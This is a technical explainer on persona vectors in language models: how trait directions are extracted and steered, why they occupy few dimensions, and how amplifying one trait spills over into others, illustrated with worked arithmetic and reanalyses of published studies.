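# Why personality trait directions in language models are low-rank, and why amplifying one trait moves others

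## What trait directions, rank and amplification mean

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. People describe its answers with personality words such as warm, servile or cruel. Over the past few years, researchers have found that many of these traits correspond to directions in the space of the model's internal numbers, and that adding more of a direction while the model writes makes the trait stronger in the text. Directions for different traits overlap, and strengthening one trait this way often changes others. Examining whether the overlap causes these changes requires a little geometry and a few terms from statistics and psychology.

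### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the network holds a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

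The values in the list at a given moment are the model's activations. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of three marks a point in a room. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, has 3,584 numbers for each token, which mark a point in a 3,584-dimensional space called its activation space. Lengths and angles work there as they do on paper. No single coordinate is special because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it, could leave the model's behaviour unchanged. That is one reason to look for a trait in a direction rather than in an individual number.

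### The recipe for a trait direction

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for finding a trait direction, which comes from "Persona vectors", a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) applied a version of it to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B.

1. Write contrasting prompts. Sun and Zhang had another model draft 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers. In front of each they put five prefixes that encourage altruism and five that encourage self-interest, which gave 500 prompts.
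2. Collect the model's answer to every prompt.
3. Filter the answers with a judge, a second language model that scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50.
4. Record the activations at a chosen layer for each remaining answer, and average them over the answer's tokens.
5. Average these vectors over all the altruistic answers, do the same for the selfish ones, and subtract the selfish average from the altruistic one.

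A trait direction, also called a persona vector, is the difference between the average activations for a trait and for its opposite. In a toy model with two-number activations, if the altruistic average were (5, 3) and the selfish average were (1, 0), the direction would be (4, 3).

Research groups vary the details. Moskvoretskii and colleagues and *Persona Matters* (2026) both use 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, and their judges also score whether an answer is coherent. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two named poles, such as joyful and miserable, and keeps only answers that score above 70 or below 30. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) starts from a dataset of texts already labelled high or low in a trait.

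In every version, the subtraction removes what the two sets of answers share, such as the topic, and keeps whatever differs on average, which can include more than the trait. For example, altruistic answers are probably also warmer, so the vector would include warmth too. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), who train traits into models in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, acknowledge that their example answers never express one trait cleanly. Some of the overlap between two trait directions may therefore come from the texts used to find them.

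The recipe also requires a model that follows instructions. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Developers turn it into a post-trained model by training it further, for example on selected conversations and on human ratings of its answers. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this further training as teaching the model to play one particular character, the helpful assistant. A base model has not learned to obey an instruction to be evil, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave theirs a description of a man named Alex who means harm, then asked what Alex would do if he found his neighbour's wallet.

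### Reading a direction and pushing along it

Projection measures how far an activation lies along a direction. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes it as dropping a perpendicular from the point onto the line. The toy altruism direction (4, 3) has length 5, so a step of length one along it is (0.8, 0.6). For an activation of (2, 1), multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives a projection of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Sun and Zhang found that prompts encouraging altruism produced answers with larger projections onto their altruism direction.

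Cosine similarity compares two directions by the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Suppose altruism has the direction (4, 3) and cheerfulness has the direction (0, 5). Their cosine is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. The cheerfulness arrow has a length of 5, and its component along altruism has a length of 3. This is its shared component, the part that a trait direction has in common with others. A cosine of 0.6 is unremarkable in two dimensions, but it would be striking in 3,584, where two random arrows almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

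Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. Adding two unit steps of altruism to the activation (2, 1) moves it to (3.6, 2.2). The altruism projection rises from 2.2 to 4.2, as intended. The cheerfulness projection, which is the second coordinate in this example, also rises, from 1 to 2.2. This unintended increase of 1.2 is the size of the push times the cosine between the two directions, 2 × 0.6.

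This arithmetic describes measurements inside the network, and behaviour need not follow them. In the Dictator Game, where a player with $100 decides how much to give away, Sun and Zhang's model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered strongly towards altruism. Steering away from altruism had weaker and less regular effects, and at its strongest it raised the amounts offered in two games. Steering towards forgiveness made the model's answers sound more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving in several games. Scoring only the tone of the answers could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from scoring the decisions.

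### Counting dimensions

The rank of a set of directions is the smallest number of independent directions needed to build them all exactly. For example, the four trait directions (2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 0), (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0) are in three-dimensional space but all lie in one plane, so their rank is 2.

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, ordered from most variance to least. For these four vectors, the first principal component runs along the first coordinate, with a variance of 4, and the second runs along the second coordinate, with a variance of 1. The vectors don't vary along the third coordinate, so the first component accounts for 80% of the total variance.

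Exact rank is a brittle measure. Give the four vectors third coordinates of 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, and the rank jumps to 3 although the arrows barely leave the table. Measured activations always contain ripples of this kind. Researchers therefore use an effective rank, which asks how many dimensions the vectors use in practice. A common choice is the participation ratio, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) define in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* as follows, with λ₁, λ₂ and so on standing for the variances along the principal components:

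PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

For the flat set, the ratio is (4 + 1)² / (4² + 1²) = 25/17, or about 1.47. The ripple adds a third variance of 0.01, which raises the ratio only to 1.48. A set that varied equally in ten dimensions and not at all in others would have a ratio of exactly 10.

The participation ratio of a set of trait directions depends on how many directions are in the set. Five directions cannot have a rank above five, however large the space, so a low value for five traits is partly a result of having only five. Larger sets have a milder form of the same problem. Under an approximation that Chun and colleagues derive, 100 vectors sampled from a space that truly uses 100 dimensions would have a participation ratio of only about 50, even if each vector had thousands of coordinates.

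The measure also depends on centring. Analysts usually subtract the average vector from each vector in the set first, as Lu and colleagues did with their vectors for different characters, and this removes whatever all the vectors share. If each of the four flat vectors had an extra 10 in its first coordinate, the participation ratio after centring would still be 1.47. Without centring, the same formula applied to mean squares instead of variances would give 1.02, because the shared component is much larger than everything else.

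### The Big Five and the comparison of trait structures

Many of the studies take their traits from the Big Five, psychology's most widely used personality scheme. The review *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents* traces the scheme to two traditions, one that analysed words for describing people and one that looked for common factors in answers to personality questionnaires. The traits are called "big" because each covers many narrower ones. Openness is curiosity and a readiness for new ideas. Conscientiousness is self-control, planning and diligence. Extraversion is sociability, energy and assertiveness. Agreeableness is a tendency to seek cooperation and harmony. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety, sadness and unstable moods.

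A correlation matrix records how traits vary together. It has a row and a column for each trait, and each entry is the correlation between two traits, from −1 to 1. Suppose ratings of many people give correlations of 0.5 between kind and cheerful, −0.1 between kind and anxious, and −0.4 between cheerful and anxious, while data from a language model give 0.75, −0.15 and −0.6 for the same pairs.

The Mantel correlation measures how well two such matrices agree. It is the ordinary correlation between their matching entries, and in this example it is exactly 1. Geng and colleagues used it to compare the relations among 385 trait directions in a model with those among the same traits in people's ratings of fictional characters. Because every trait occurs in many pairs, the entries are not independent and standard significance tests do not apply. Researchers instead shuffle the trait labels of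 one matrix thousands of times and count how often the shuffled version agrees with the other matrix as well as the original does.

Two matrices can have a perfect Mantel correlation without being equal. In the example, all three model entries are 1.5 times as large as the human ones. The Mantel correlation is unaffected by this difference because it measures only the pattern of the entries. A regression line through the matching entries shows the difference in its slope, which is 1.5.

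### The two claims and the two senses of amplification

One claim examined here is that trait directions all lie in a space with few dimensions. Bhandari and colleagues, for instance, conclude that the Big Five in their models occupy a "low-rank shared subspace". A subspace is a flat slice of a larger space, as a tabletop is of a room. The other claim is that this sharing makes related traits move together, because amplifying one trait also changes the component it shares with the others.

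In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, by 18% of the change in nervousness. Hunter and colleagues call a change in one trait after an intervention aimed at another "spillover". They use "drift" for the part of spillover that appears whichever trait is targeted. Because of drift, traits can move together even when they are unrelated to the trait the researcher chose.

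"Amplification" has two meanings in this literature. In work on steering, it means strengthening a trait by changing the model's activations, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses "amplify" in roughly this way. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) coined "structural amplification" in *From Five Dimensions to Many* for a finding about simulated questionnaires. When language models filled in psychological scales on behalf of real people, the correlations between scales followed the human pattern but were stronger, with a regression slope above 1. They did not steer the models or measure activations.

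Exaggerated correlations and shared directions do not imply each other. Spillover is defined without a human benchmark, so if steering towards kindness raised cheerfulness exactly as much as the human correlation would predict, there would be plenty of spillover but the slope would be 1. A simulated respondent who never misreads a question or ticks a box carelessly would show stronger correlations than real people do, whatever the geometry inside the model. Liu and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. To connect the exaggerated correlations to shared directions, one would have to show that a model's activations vary mainly along those directions as it answers for different people, and that removing this shared variation brings the slope back towards 1.

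## Theoretical reasons for low rank, and what amplifying a shared direction should do

Psychologists often describe many traits with a few common factors, and the same idea works for trait directions. Scale each direction to length one and write it as

trait direction = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + remainder

The factors are directions of length one, at right angles to each other. A trait's loading on a factor is a number between −1 and 1 that gives the amount of that factor in the trait, and the remainder belongs to that trait alone. If the remainders are at right angles to the factors and to one another, the cosine between two trait directions is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. For example, two traits that share only one factor, each with a loading of 0.6, have a cosine of 0.36.

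One shared factor can greatly lower the effective rank, as an invented example shows. Of 100 trait directions, half have a loading of 0.6 on a single factor and half have a loading of −0.6. The factor accounts for 36% of each direction's squared length, and the other 64% is specific to the trait. The participation ratio is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.36²), or about 7. A low participation ratio is therefore compatible with traits that are mostly distinct, and it doesn't give the number of factors. If all 100 loadings were 0.6, subtracting the average vector would remove the factor and the ratio would rise to 99.

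There are at least four possible reasons for strong common factors. More than one may be true, but they predict different things.

### Traits that go together in human text

Characters that writers call kind are often patient and cheerful too. A model that predicts text well has to learn these patterns, and one compact way to do so is to encode what the traits have in common, such as the writer's general approval of a character.

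In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how this could happen in a network small enough to analyse. They trained autoencoders, which compress an input into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The compressed list had only 200 numbers, so the words' directions had to overlap, and the presence of one word affected the reconstruction of others. This effect is noise when the words are unrelated, but it can improve the reconstruction when they are related. For example, a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas". The network therefore arranged the words in clusters of related meaning.

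The clusters weakened when the researchers allowed 800 numbers, and they returned with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. According to Prieto and colleagues, they returned because keeping every word separate requires a total squared weight that grows with the number of words, while a solution that relies on shared structure needs only as much as the number of dimensions available. Their networks handle single words and are far simpler than a transformer, so this work demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't establish how much of the overlap between traits it produces.

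Trait directions could overlap even without sentences that mention both traits. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that the arrangement of word representations persists even after large changes to how often words occur together, and attributes this to a hidden variable that affects many words at once. If trait words behave the same way, deleting every sentence that contains both "kind" and "cheerful" would barely change the angle between their representations, because the many other words that each occurs with would still reflect the hidden variable.

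If this explanation is right, the cosines between trait directions should match the correlations between traits in people's descriptions of each other, including their signs. The pattern should already be present in base models, with about as many strong factors as in human ratings. The overlap might also weaken in models with more dimensions. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions for word meanings, such as beautiful to ugly and soft to hard. Three principal components covered over 45% of the variance in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and over 33% in one with 70 billion, compared with about 9% if the directions were all at right angles. This hints that overlap weakens with width, but the two models differ in many other ways, so they can't establish a trend.

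Beckmann and Butlin suggest a related reason based on capacity. A model of fixed size can represent more if its characters share most of their machinery and differ along only a few directions. This would explain why trait directions span few dimensions, but it doesn't predict which traits should be close together.

### One character set apart by post-training

Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model in 2026. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise it, a model learns to simulate many characters from ordinary text, because simulating the writer or speaker helps it predict the next word. Post-training then makes the model more likely to simulate the helpful assistant, without deleting the other characters.

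This could create a common factor if the assistant's activations are some distance from those of other characters. To answer as a cruel, lazy or melancholy character, the model would have to move out of the assistant's region. Every trait direction measured against the assistant's ordinary answers would then include this same shift.

If this is right, there should be a single strong factor that appears or grows during post-training. A trait's loading on it should depend on how foreign the trait is to the assistant. The directions for cruelty and melancholy could then have a large cosine even if the two traits were unrelated in people. The difference between two characters equally far from the assistant, such as a gloomy villain and a furious one, should contain little of the factor. An obvious candidate for the factor is the Assistant Axis, the main direction of variation that Lu and colleagues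 found among characters.

This explanation accounts for one dimension. If trait directions have three or four strong factors, the others need a different origin.

### A few attention heads

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one and add their output to the residual stream. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that a few heads largely control persona in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They studied six personas: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humorous, passionate and loser.

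Izawa and colleagues first computed each persona vector at many points inside the network. In the residual stream, the vector changed direction sharply after the attention step of one layer, usually layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and then kept that direction through the remaining layers. Within that layer, they scored each head by how much it contributed to the persona vector. The same three heads scored highest for every persona, and steering them one at a time strengthened the personas. They named these heads "style modulation heads".

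The researchers also told Qwen to adopt a persona while they set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero. The persona weakened sharply, while coherence and scores on a general knowledge test held steady. Zeroing random heads had no such effect. However, this test zeroed heads in layers 20, 15 and 19, so it doesn't show that three heads alone produce the persona. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the high-scoring heads were spread over several layers.

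A bottleneck of this kind sets only a loose limit on the rank. Each head in the two smaller models computes 128 numbers, so it can write to at most 128 dimensions of the residual stream, and three heads can write to at most 384. That is enough for hundreds of trait directions at right angles to each other. If trait directions occupy only two to five dimensions, something else must explain why the heads use so few of the dimensions available to them. The heads may be where factors learned from text or from post-training enter the stream.

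The explanation can still be tested. If the heads create the low rank, trait directions should become more alike at the layer where those heads write, and removing the heads should weaken many traits together. Models in which such heads are spread over several layers should also have a higher effective rank.

### What the extraction recipe adds

The shared component may also come from the method. Instructions to be cruel and to be melancholy specify different traits, but both also require the model to play an unusual role, which an instruction to be helpful does not. Subtracting the helpful baseline therefore leaves the effect of playing an unusual role in both trait vectors.

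Xu and Sun (2026) measured an effect of this kind in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarian ethics, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. Each vector came from contrasting an instruction to apply the framework with a neutral instruction. They then split the pair into a shared part, half the sum of the two vectors, and a specific part, half their difference. In three open models, the specific part held only 5–8% of the squared length, which implies a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90 between the two vectors.

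The shared part was closer to the direction for "apply some ethical framework" than to the direction for an irrelevant paragraph of similar length, so it did not come merely from a longer prompt. It also affected behaviour. Steering with either vector moved the scores for both frameworks in much the same way, whereas written instructions raised one score and lowered the other. In Llama and OLMo, the two vectors often produced the same changed answer, word for word.

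The same recipe worked better when Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. These vectors had much less in common, and each moved the answers towards its own tone. Personality traits might resemble the tones more than the ethical theories, since a judge can recognise many traits from style alone.

Unbalanced example texts can also add a shared component. In an experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), about 90% of the examples for each concept came from one cluster of topics. Vectors from one averaging method had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and their steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the concept vectors gave a score of 0.583. Trait directions computed from answers to the same 20 questions could share a component for a similar reason, if the trait changes which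 subjects the answers focus on.

If the method creates the overlap, changing the method should reduce it. Contrasting opposite poles of a trait should give smaller cosines between trait directions than contrasting the trait with neutral, because both sides then ask the model to play a part. The post-training explanation also predicts this, but the two explanations make different predictions in other cases. If the overlap comes from the instructions, it should appear in a base model whenever only one side of the contrast describes a character, and it should disappear when the directions come from existing texts rather than text the model was instructed to write.

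*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used a different method, fitting regressions that predict Big Five scores from activations. The resulting directions had little overlap between traits, which shows that the overlap depends on the method. Regression could produce this result even if the traits share structure in the model, because a regression for one trait tends to discount whatever also varies with the others.

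### How a push along one direction moves another

The shared component affects projections in the same way as in the example of altruism and cheerfulness, whatever its origin. If trait directions A and B both have length one, a step along A raises the projection on B by the size of the step times the cosine between A and B. With a cosine of 0.6, a step of 10 raises the projection on A by 10 and the projection on B by 6.

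A researcher who wants to raise A without B can subtract the overlap. The direction A − 0.6 × B is at right angles to B, and its length is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. If it is rescaled to length one, a step of 10 along it raises A's projection by 8 instead of 10 and leaves B's unchanged. Getting the full 10 takes a step 1.25 times as large. Removing the overlap with several traits weakens the push further. If all five Big Five directions had cosines of 0.6 with each other, a direction with the other four removed would keep about 0.70 of the push on its own trait. These numbers are illustrative, but the same calculation works for any set of directions.

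When Bhandari and colleagues forced their Big Five directions to be exactly orthogonal, the traits became less dependent on each other, but steering became substantially weaker. They suspect that removing the shared components pushed the activations outside the model's natural range. The loss of projection is a simpler possible reason. Larger steering steps would distinguish the two explanations, because they would make up for lost projection but would not help if the orthogonal directions pushed activations outside that range.

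Kozlowski and Boutyline tested the link between projections and behaviour by steering a word's representation along one of their 32 axes and asking the model to rate the word on another. For example, they steered "piano" towards beautiful and checked whether the model became more likely to call it soft. They changed only the word's own tokens, so the steering could not directly force the answer. Across pairs of axes, the size and sign of the spillover followed the cosine between the two axes. Both the intended effects and the spillover were weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but only for one-word ratings of things such as pianos, not for the model's own character.

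### When spillover should be symmetric

The cosine between the directions for traits A and B is the same in either order. If the later layers detect each trait along its own direction, steering A should therefore affect B as much as steering B affects A.

Behavioural scores need rescaling before they can show this symmetry. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one unit of steering along A raises A's score by 10 points, and one unit along B raises B's score by 30. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, steering A raises B by 0.6 × 30 = 18 points, while steering B raises A by only 0.6 × 10 = 6. Dividing each effect by what the affected trait gains when steered directly gives 0.6 in both cases. Dividing by the gain in the steered trait instead would give 1.8 and 0.2, and the symmetry would be lost.

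The prediction assumes that the same direction can be used both to detect a trait and to change it, which there is some reason to doubt. Suppose the averages of two groups of activations differ by one unit in each of two coordinates, so the difference between them is (1, 1). If the variance within each group is 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second, a good detector should give the second coordinate less weight. The standard formula divides each difference by the variance, which gives (1, 0.25).

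Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these two kinds, for truthfulness and sentiment, in three models. They matched the side effects on unrelated text so that no direction could appear better at steering just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between averages than the best detector was. They did not study personality traits. Their detectors also show what an outside observer can read from the model, and its later layers may use still other directions.

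Spillover can be one-way if the model detects traits along different directions from those used to steer them. Suppose the model detects trait A by the first coordinate and trait B by the second, and that steering A adds (1, 0) while steering B adds (0.6, 0.8). The two steering directions have a cosine of 0.6. Steering B raises A by 0.6, but steering A does not change B. Symmetric spillover would therefore support the simple account, but asymmetric spillover would not rule out shared directions. Symmetry has been easiest to examine in experiments that train a model to have one trait and then measure the others.

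### How correlations between traits become exaggerated

A factor model can also describe scores, with each person's score on a trait equal to a common factor times a loading, plus a part specific to the trait. If the factor and the score both have a variance of 1 and the loading is 0.6, the factor contributes 0.36 of the score's variance and the specific part contributes 0.64. Two traits with this loading have a correlation of 0.36.

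If the specific part is halved to 0.32 and the factor is unchanged, each score has a total variance of 0.68. The correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.36 / 0.68, or 0.53, which is 1.47 times the original. With loadings of 0.8, it rises from 0.64 to 0.64 / 0.82, or 0.78, which is 1.22 times the original. Strong correlations grow proportionally less because they are already closer to 1. A weak correlation of 0.10 would nearly double, to 0.18.

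This derivation is an illustration and doesn't come from the studies of simulated questionnaires, but it suggests a way to check their results. The ratio of model correlations to human ones should shrink as the human correlations get stronger, so a plot of one against the other should curve. Fitting a straight line can hide this. In the example, when the human correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.64, the model's rises from 0.53 to 0.78, a slope of about 0.9, even though the model exaggerates both correlations. A slope above 1 would come mainly from the weaker correlations.

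Doubling the variance of the factor gives a correlation of 0.72 / 1.36, or 0.53, the same as halving the specific part. The exaggeration could therefore come from a simulated respondent who never answers carelessly, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or from a model whose activations vary too much along a shared direction, and correlations alone cannot distinguish the two. The variances could help if the scores keep their original scale, because each score's variance falls from 1 to 0.68 when the specific part is halved and rises to 1.36 when the factor's variance is doubled.

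Ordinary steering would not exaggerate correlations, because adding the same vector for every simulated person raises everyone's scores by the same amount, as long as the model responds linearly. This changes the averages but not the correlations. To exaggerate correlations, the model would have to increase the differences between people along the shared direction. Spillover from steering and exaggerated correlations could therefore depend on the same direction but come from different operations.

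### Persona vectors as rank-one amplifiers

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, describe an operation that does stretch differences. Their main aim is a steadier way of scoring the Big Five, and they support it with a theory of persona vectors. A central lemma calls these vectors approximate rank-one amplifiers. It concerns the change in an activation h after a model has acquired a trait through altered weights:

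change in h = c × (h · μ) × μ + a small error

Here μ is the trait direction scaled to length one, h · μ is the projection of h onto μ, and c is a positive constant. The formula adds c times that projection along μ, so if c is 0.5, a projection of 2 becomes 3. The operation has rank one because, apart from the error, every change lies along the single direction μ.

Steering adds a fixed amount, while this operation multiplies what is already there. Applying it to a shared factor could exaggerate correlations between traits. Multiplying everyone's position on the factor by 1.41 doubles the factor's variance, which raises the correlation in the earlier example from 0.36 to 0.53. Applying the operation to a shared factor extrapolates from the lemma, which is about the direction of one trait at a time.

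The lemma provides less support than a proven result would, because the paper gives no proof and the equation repeats one already assumed for a well-trained model. The equation also implies that training for extraversion would make the model more introverted wherever its activations already lay on the introverted side. For example, an activation with a projection of −2 would move to −3. Adding a fixed amount in the extraverted direction would avoid this problem.

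The paper's other main assumption is local linearity. For a small enough push, a trait's score should change in proportion to the push's component along that trait's direction, with an error that can grow with the square of the push. The assumption covers only pushes up to a certain size, which may differ between traits. It also requires that a trait's score respond along the same direction that steering uses, which is the premise behind symmetric spillover.

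Ma and colleagues use these assumptions to derive results about combining traits. If two trait directions have a cosine of 0.6 and the model already has a full dose of the first, it needs only about 0.4 of a dose of the second to express both, because the first also raises the second trait by 0.6. For directions with a negative cosine, they conclude that no dose of the second can preserve both traits. But this conclusion depends on holding the first dose at one. With a cosine of −0.2, doses of 1.25 for both would leave each trait with 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, provided that the larger push stayed within the linear range. Another of their theorems assumes that the Big Five directions are all at right angles, although they list as a limitation that these directions can be correlated.

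### Where the linear predictions should fail

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that steering linearly changes the log-odds of a persona, which is the logarithm of the probability that the persona applies divided by the probability that it does not. The probability itself cannot follow a linear rule because it must stay between 0 and 1. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make statements typical of traits such as narcissism, while varying the steering strength and the number of examples in the prompt. Their formula predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98.

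On this view, the visible effect of a push depends on how often the model already shows the trait. Raising the log-odds by 1 takes a behaviour from 50% to 73%, but a rare one only from 2% to about 5%. Spillover into a trait that the model almost never shows would therefore look small even if the two trait directions had a large cosine. Spillover between two traits could also look asymmetric only because their starting rates differ.

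Increasing the steering strength can reverse an effect. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what steering does in a simplified transformer and checked the pattern in eleven language models. As strength increases, the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. The probability of most individual words rises to a peak and then falls, and words outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than words within it. Spillover might therefore shrink while the intended effect is still growing, and a study that used a single strength could miss this change.

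At very high steering strengths, the text becomes incoherent. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes this to activations leaving the region that training produces, after which the later layers can no longer decode them reliably. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapsed sooner when they pushed their models towards extreme personas than when they pushed them back towards neutral behaviour. A judge that scores incoherent text may report changes in many traits at once, but those changes would be weak evidence about the angles between trait directions.

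## Measurements of how many dimensions trait directions occupy

Three research groups have run principal component analysis on sets of trait or character directions, and all three describe the result as low-dimensional. Their sets range from five directions to more than four hundred, so the raw percentages of variance explained are not comparable. Each percentage needs a baseline, the figure the same analysis would give for the same number of equal-length directions that had nothing in common.

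### Five directions for the Big Five

Bhandari and colleagues built one direction for each Big Five trait, using 5,000 texts labelled high in the trait and 5,000 labelled low. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text and standardised the coordinates so that a few very large ones wouldn't dominate. At each layer, they subtracted the low average from the high average. They then averaged these differences over the layers, giving more weight to layers that better separated high from low. Three principal components of the five resulting directions accounted for 93–96% of the variance in all four models for which they report shares.

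Five directions span at most five dimensions, so a few components will explain much of their variance even without any compression. Suppose all five are at right angles and equally long. Subtracting their average leaves five vectors that add up to zero, so they span only four dimensions. The variance splits evenly among those four, so three components explain 75% of it. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would give almost the same result, because they are nearly at right angles.

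The published shares also give an effective rank. In LLaMA-8B, the first three components hold 53.1%, 27.5% and 15.6%, which leaves 3.7% for the fourth. The participation ratio is

1 / (0.531² + 0.275² + 0.156² + 0.037²) ≈ 2.6

The maximum is 4. The same calculation for the other models gives similar values.

| Directions | 1st component | 2nd | 3rd | Three together | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
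| LLaMA-8B | 53.1% | 27.5% | 15.6% | 96.3% | 2.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 53.8% | 29.1% | 13.5% | 96.4% | 2.5 |
| Ministral-24B | 55.6% | 27.0% | 13.3% | 95.9% | 2.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 50.2% | 26.0% | 17.2% | 93.4% | 2.8 |
| Five at right angles | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 4.0 |

The Big Five directions do overlap, but a drop from 4 to about 2.6 is much smaller than one might expect from "96% in three components". The overlap is as strong in the Mistral model with 24 billion parameters as in the one with 8 billion.

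Five directions are also weak evidence of how many dimensions a longer list of traits would use. With 4 as the ceiling, the small-sample approximation of Chun and colleagues converts an observed effective rank of 2.6 to 1 / (1/2.6 − 1/4), or about 7. Across the four models, the estimates range from roughly 7 to 10. The formula is crude for so few directions, and the Big Five are not a random sample of traits. Psychologists use them because they are broad and fairly distinct. Still, an effective rank of 2.6 for five traits is compatible with a personality space of seven or more dimensions.

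### Hundreds of traits and characters

Longer lists avoid most of this problem. Geng and colleagues extracted their 385 directions from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. For each pole of a trait scale, the model played five fictional characters with extreme ratings on that scale and answered ten scenarios three times as each character, giving up to 150 answers before filtering. The first component of the 385 directions explains 37% of the variance, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%.

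If the 385 directions were at right angles to each other, two components would hold about 0.5% of the variance. If they were random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space, two components would hold less than 1%. The observed 59% is far too high to be explained by the number of directions.

Geng and colleagues report a participation ratio of 5.16, but also that 21 components are needed to reach 90% of the variance. These results are consistent because the participation ratio squares each component's share of the variance, which makes it depend almost entirely on the largest shares. The first two components hold 37% and 22%, so the ratio could not exceed about 5.5 even if the other 41% were spread thinly over hundreds of dimensions. A value near 5 therefore indicates two dominant dimensions and a long tail rather than five personality factors.

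Some of that tail is measurement noise. When Geng and colleagues computed a trait's direction separately from different pairs of characters, the directions had a median correlation of 0.595. The standard formula for the reliability of an average gives about 0.88 for a direction averaged over five such pairs, so roughly 12% of its squared length would come from the particular characters chosen. Noise of this kind mostly adds small components.

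Reusing characters across scales could also lower the rank. Each of the 385 scales uses ten characters, but only 877 different characters fill the 3,850 places, so the average character appears in more than four scales. The directions for two scales that share a character would partly reflect that character, as well as any overlap between the traits. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because directions extracted without character names still resemble human trait structure fairly closely.

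The choice of traits also affects the measured rank. About a fifth of all pairs in the list fall within groups linked by correlations of at least 0.8 in human ratings, so the list contains many near-synonyms. Repeating some traits more than others lowers the effective rank regardless of the model. For example, if one of 20 perfectly independent traits appeared under 181 names and the others under one name each, the 200 directions would have a participation ratio of about 1.2. If English has unusually many words for warmth, a list drawn from English will make warmth look like a dominant dimension.

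Lu and colleagues started from characters instead, using another model to help draw up 275 roles, including *gamer*, *oracle* and *hive*. They collected 1,200 answers per role in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A judge separated answers that fully adopted the role from those in which the model still called itself an AI, so one role could yield two vectors. The total per model ranged from 377 to 463 vectors. Explaining 70% of the variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

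Two vectors for the same role are probably similar, so the total number of vectors is too high a baseline. But even if each role's vectors were identical and different roles were at right angles, explaining 70% of the variance would take roughly 160 components in each model, far more than 19.

Lu and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 240 traits, using prompts that encouraged each trait and prompts that encouraged the opposite behaviour. Four components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven did in Llama. If the traits were at right angles to one another, it would take 168. In the results of Geng and colleagues, the first three components explain less than 70%, so reaching that share would take at least four. The two groups used different trait lists, prompts and models, so their agreement is better evidence for a few dominant dimensions than either result alone.

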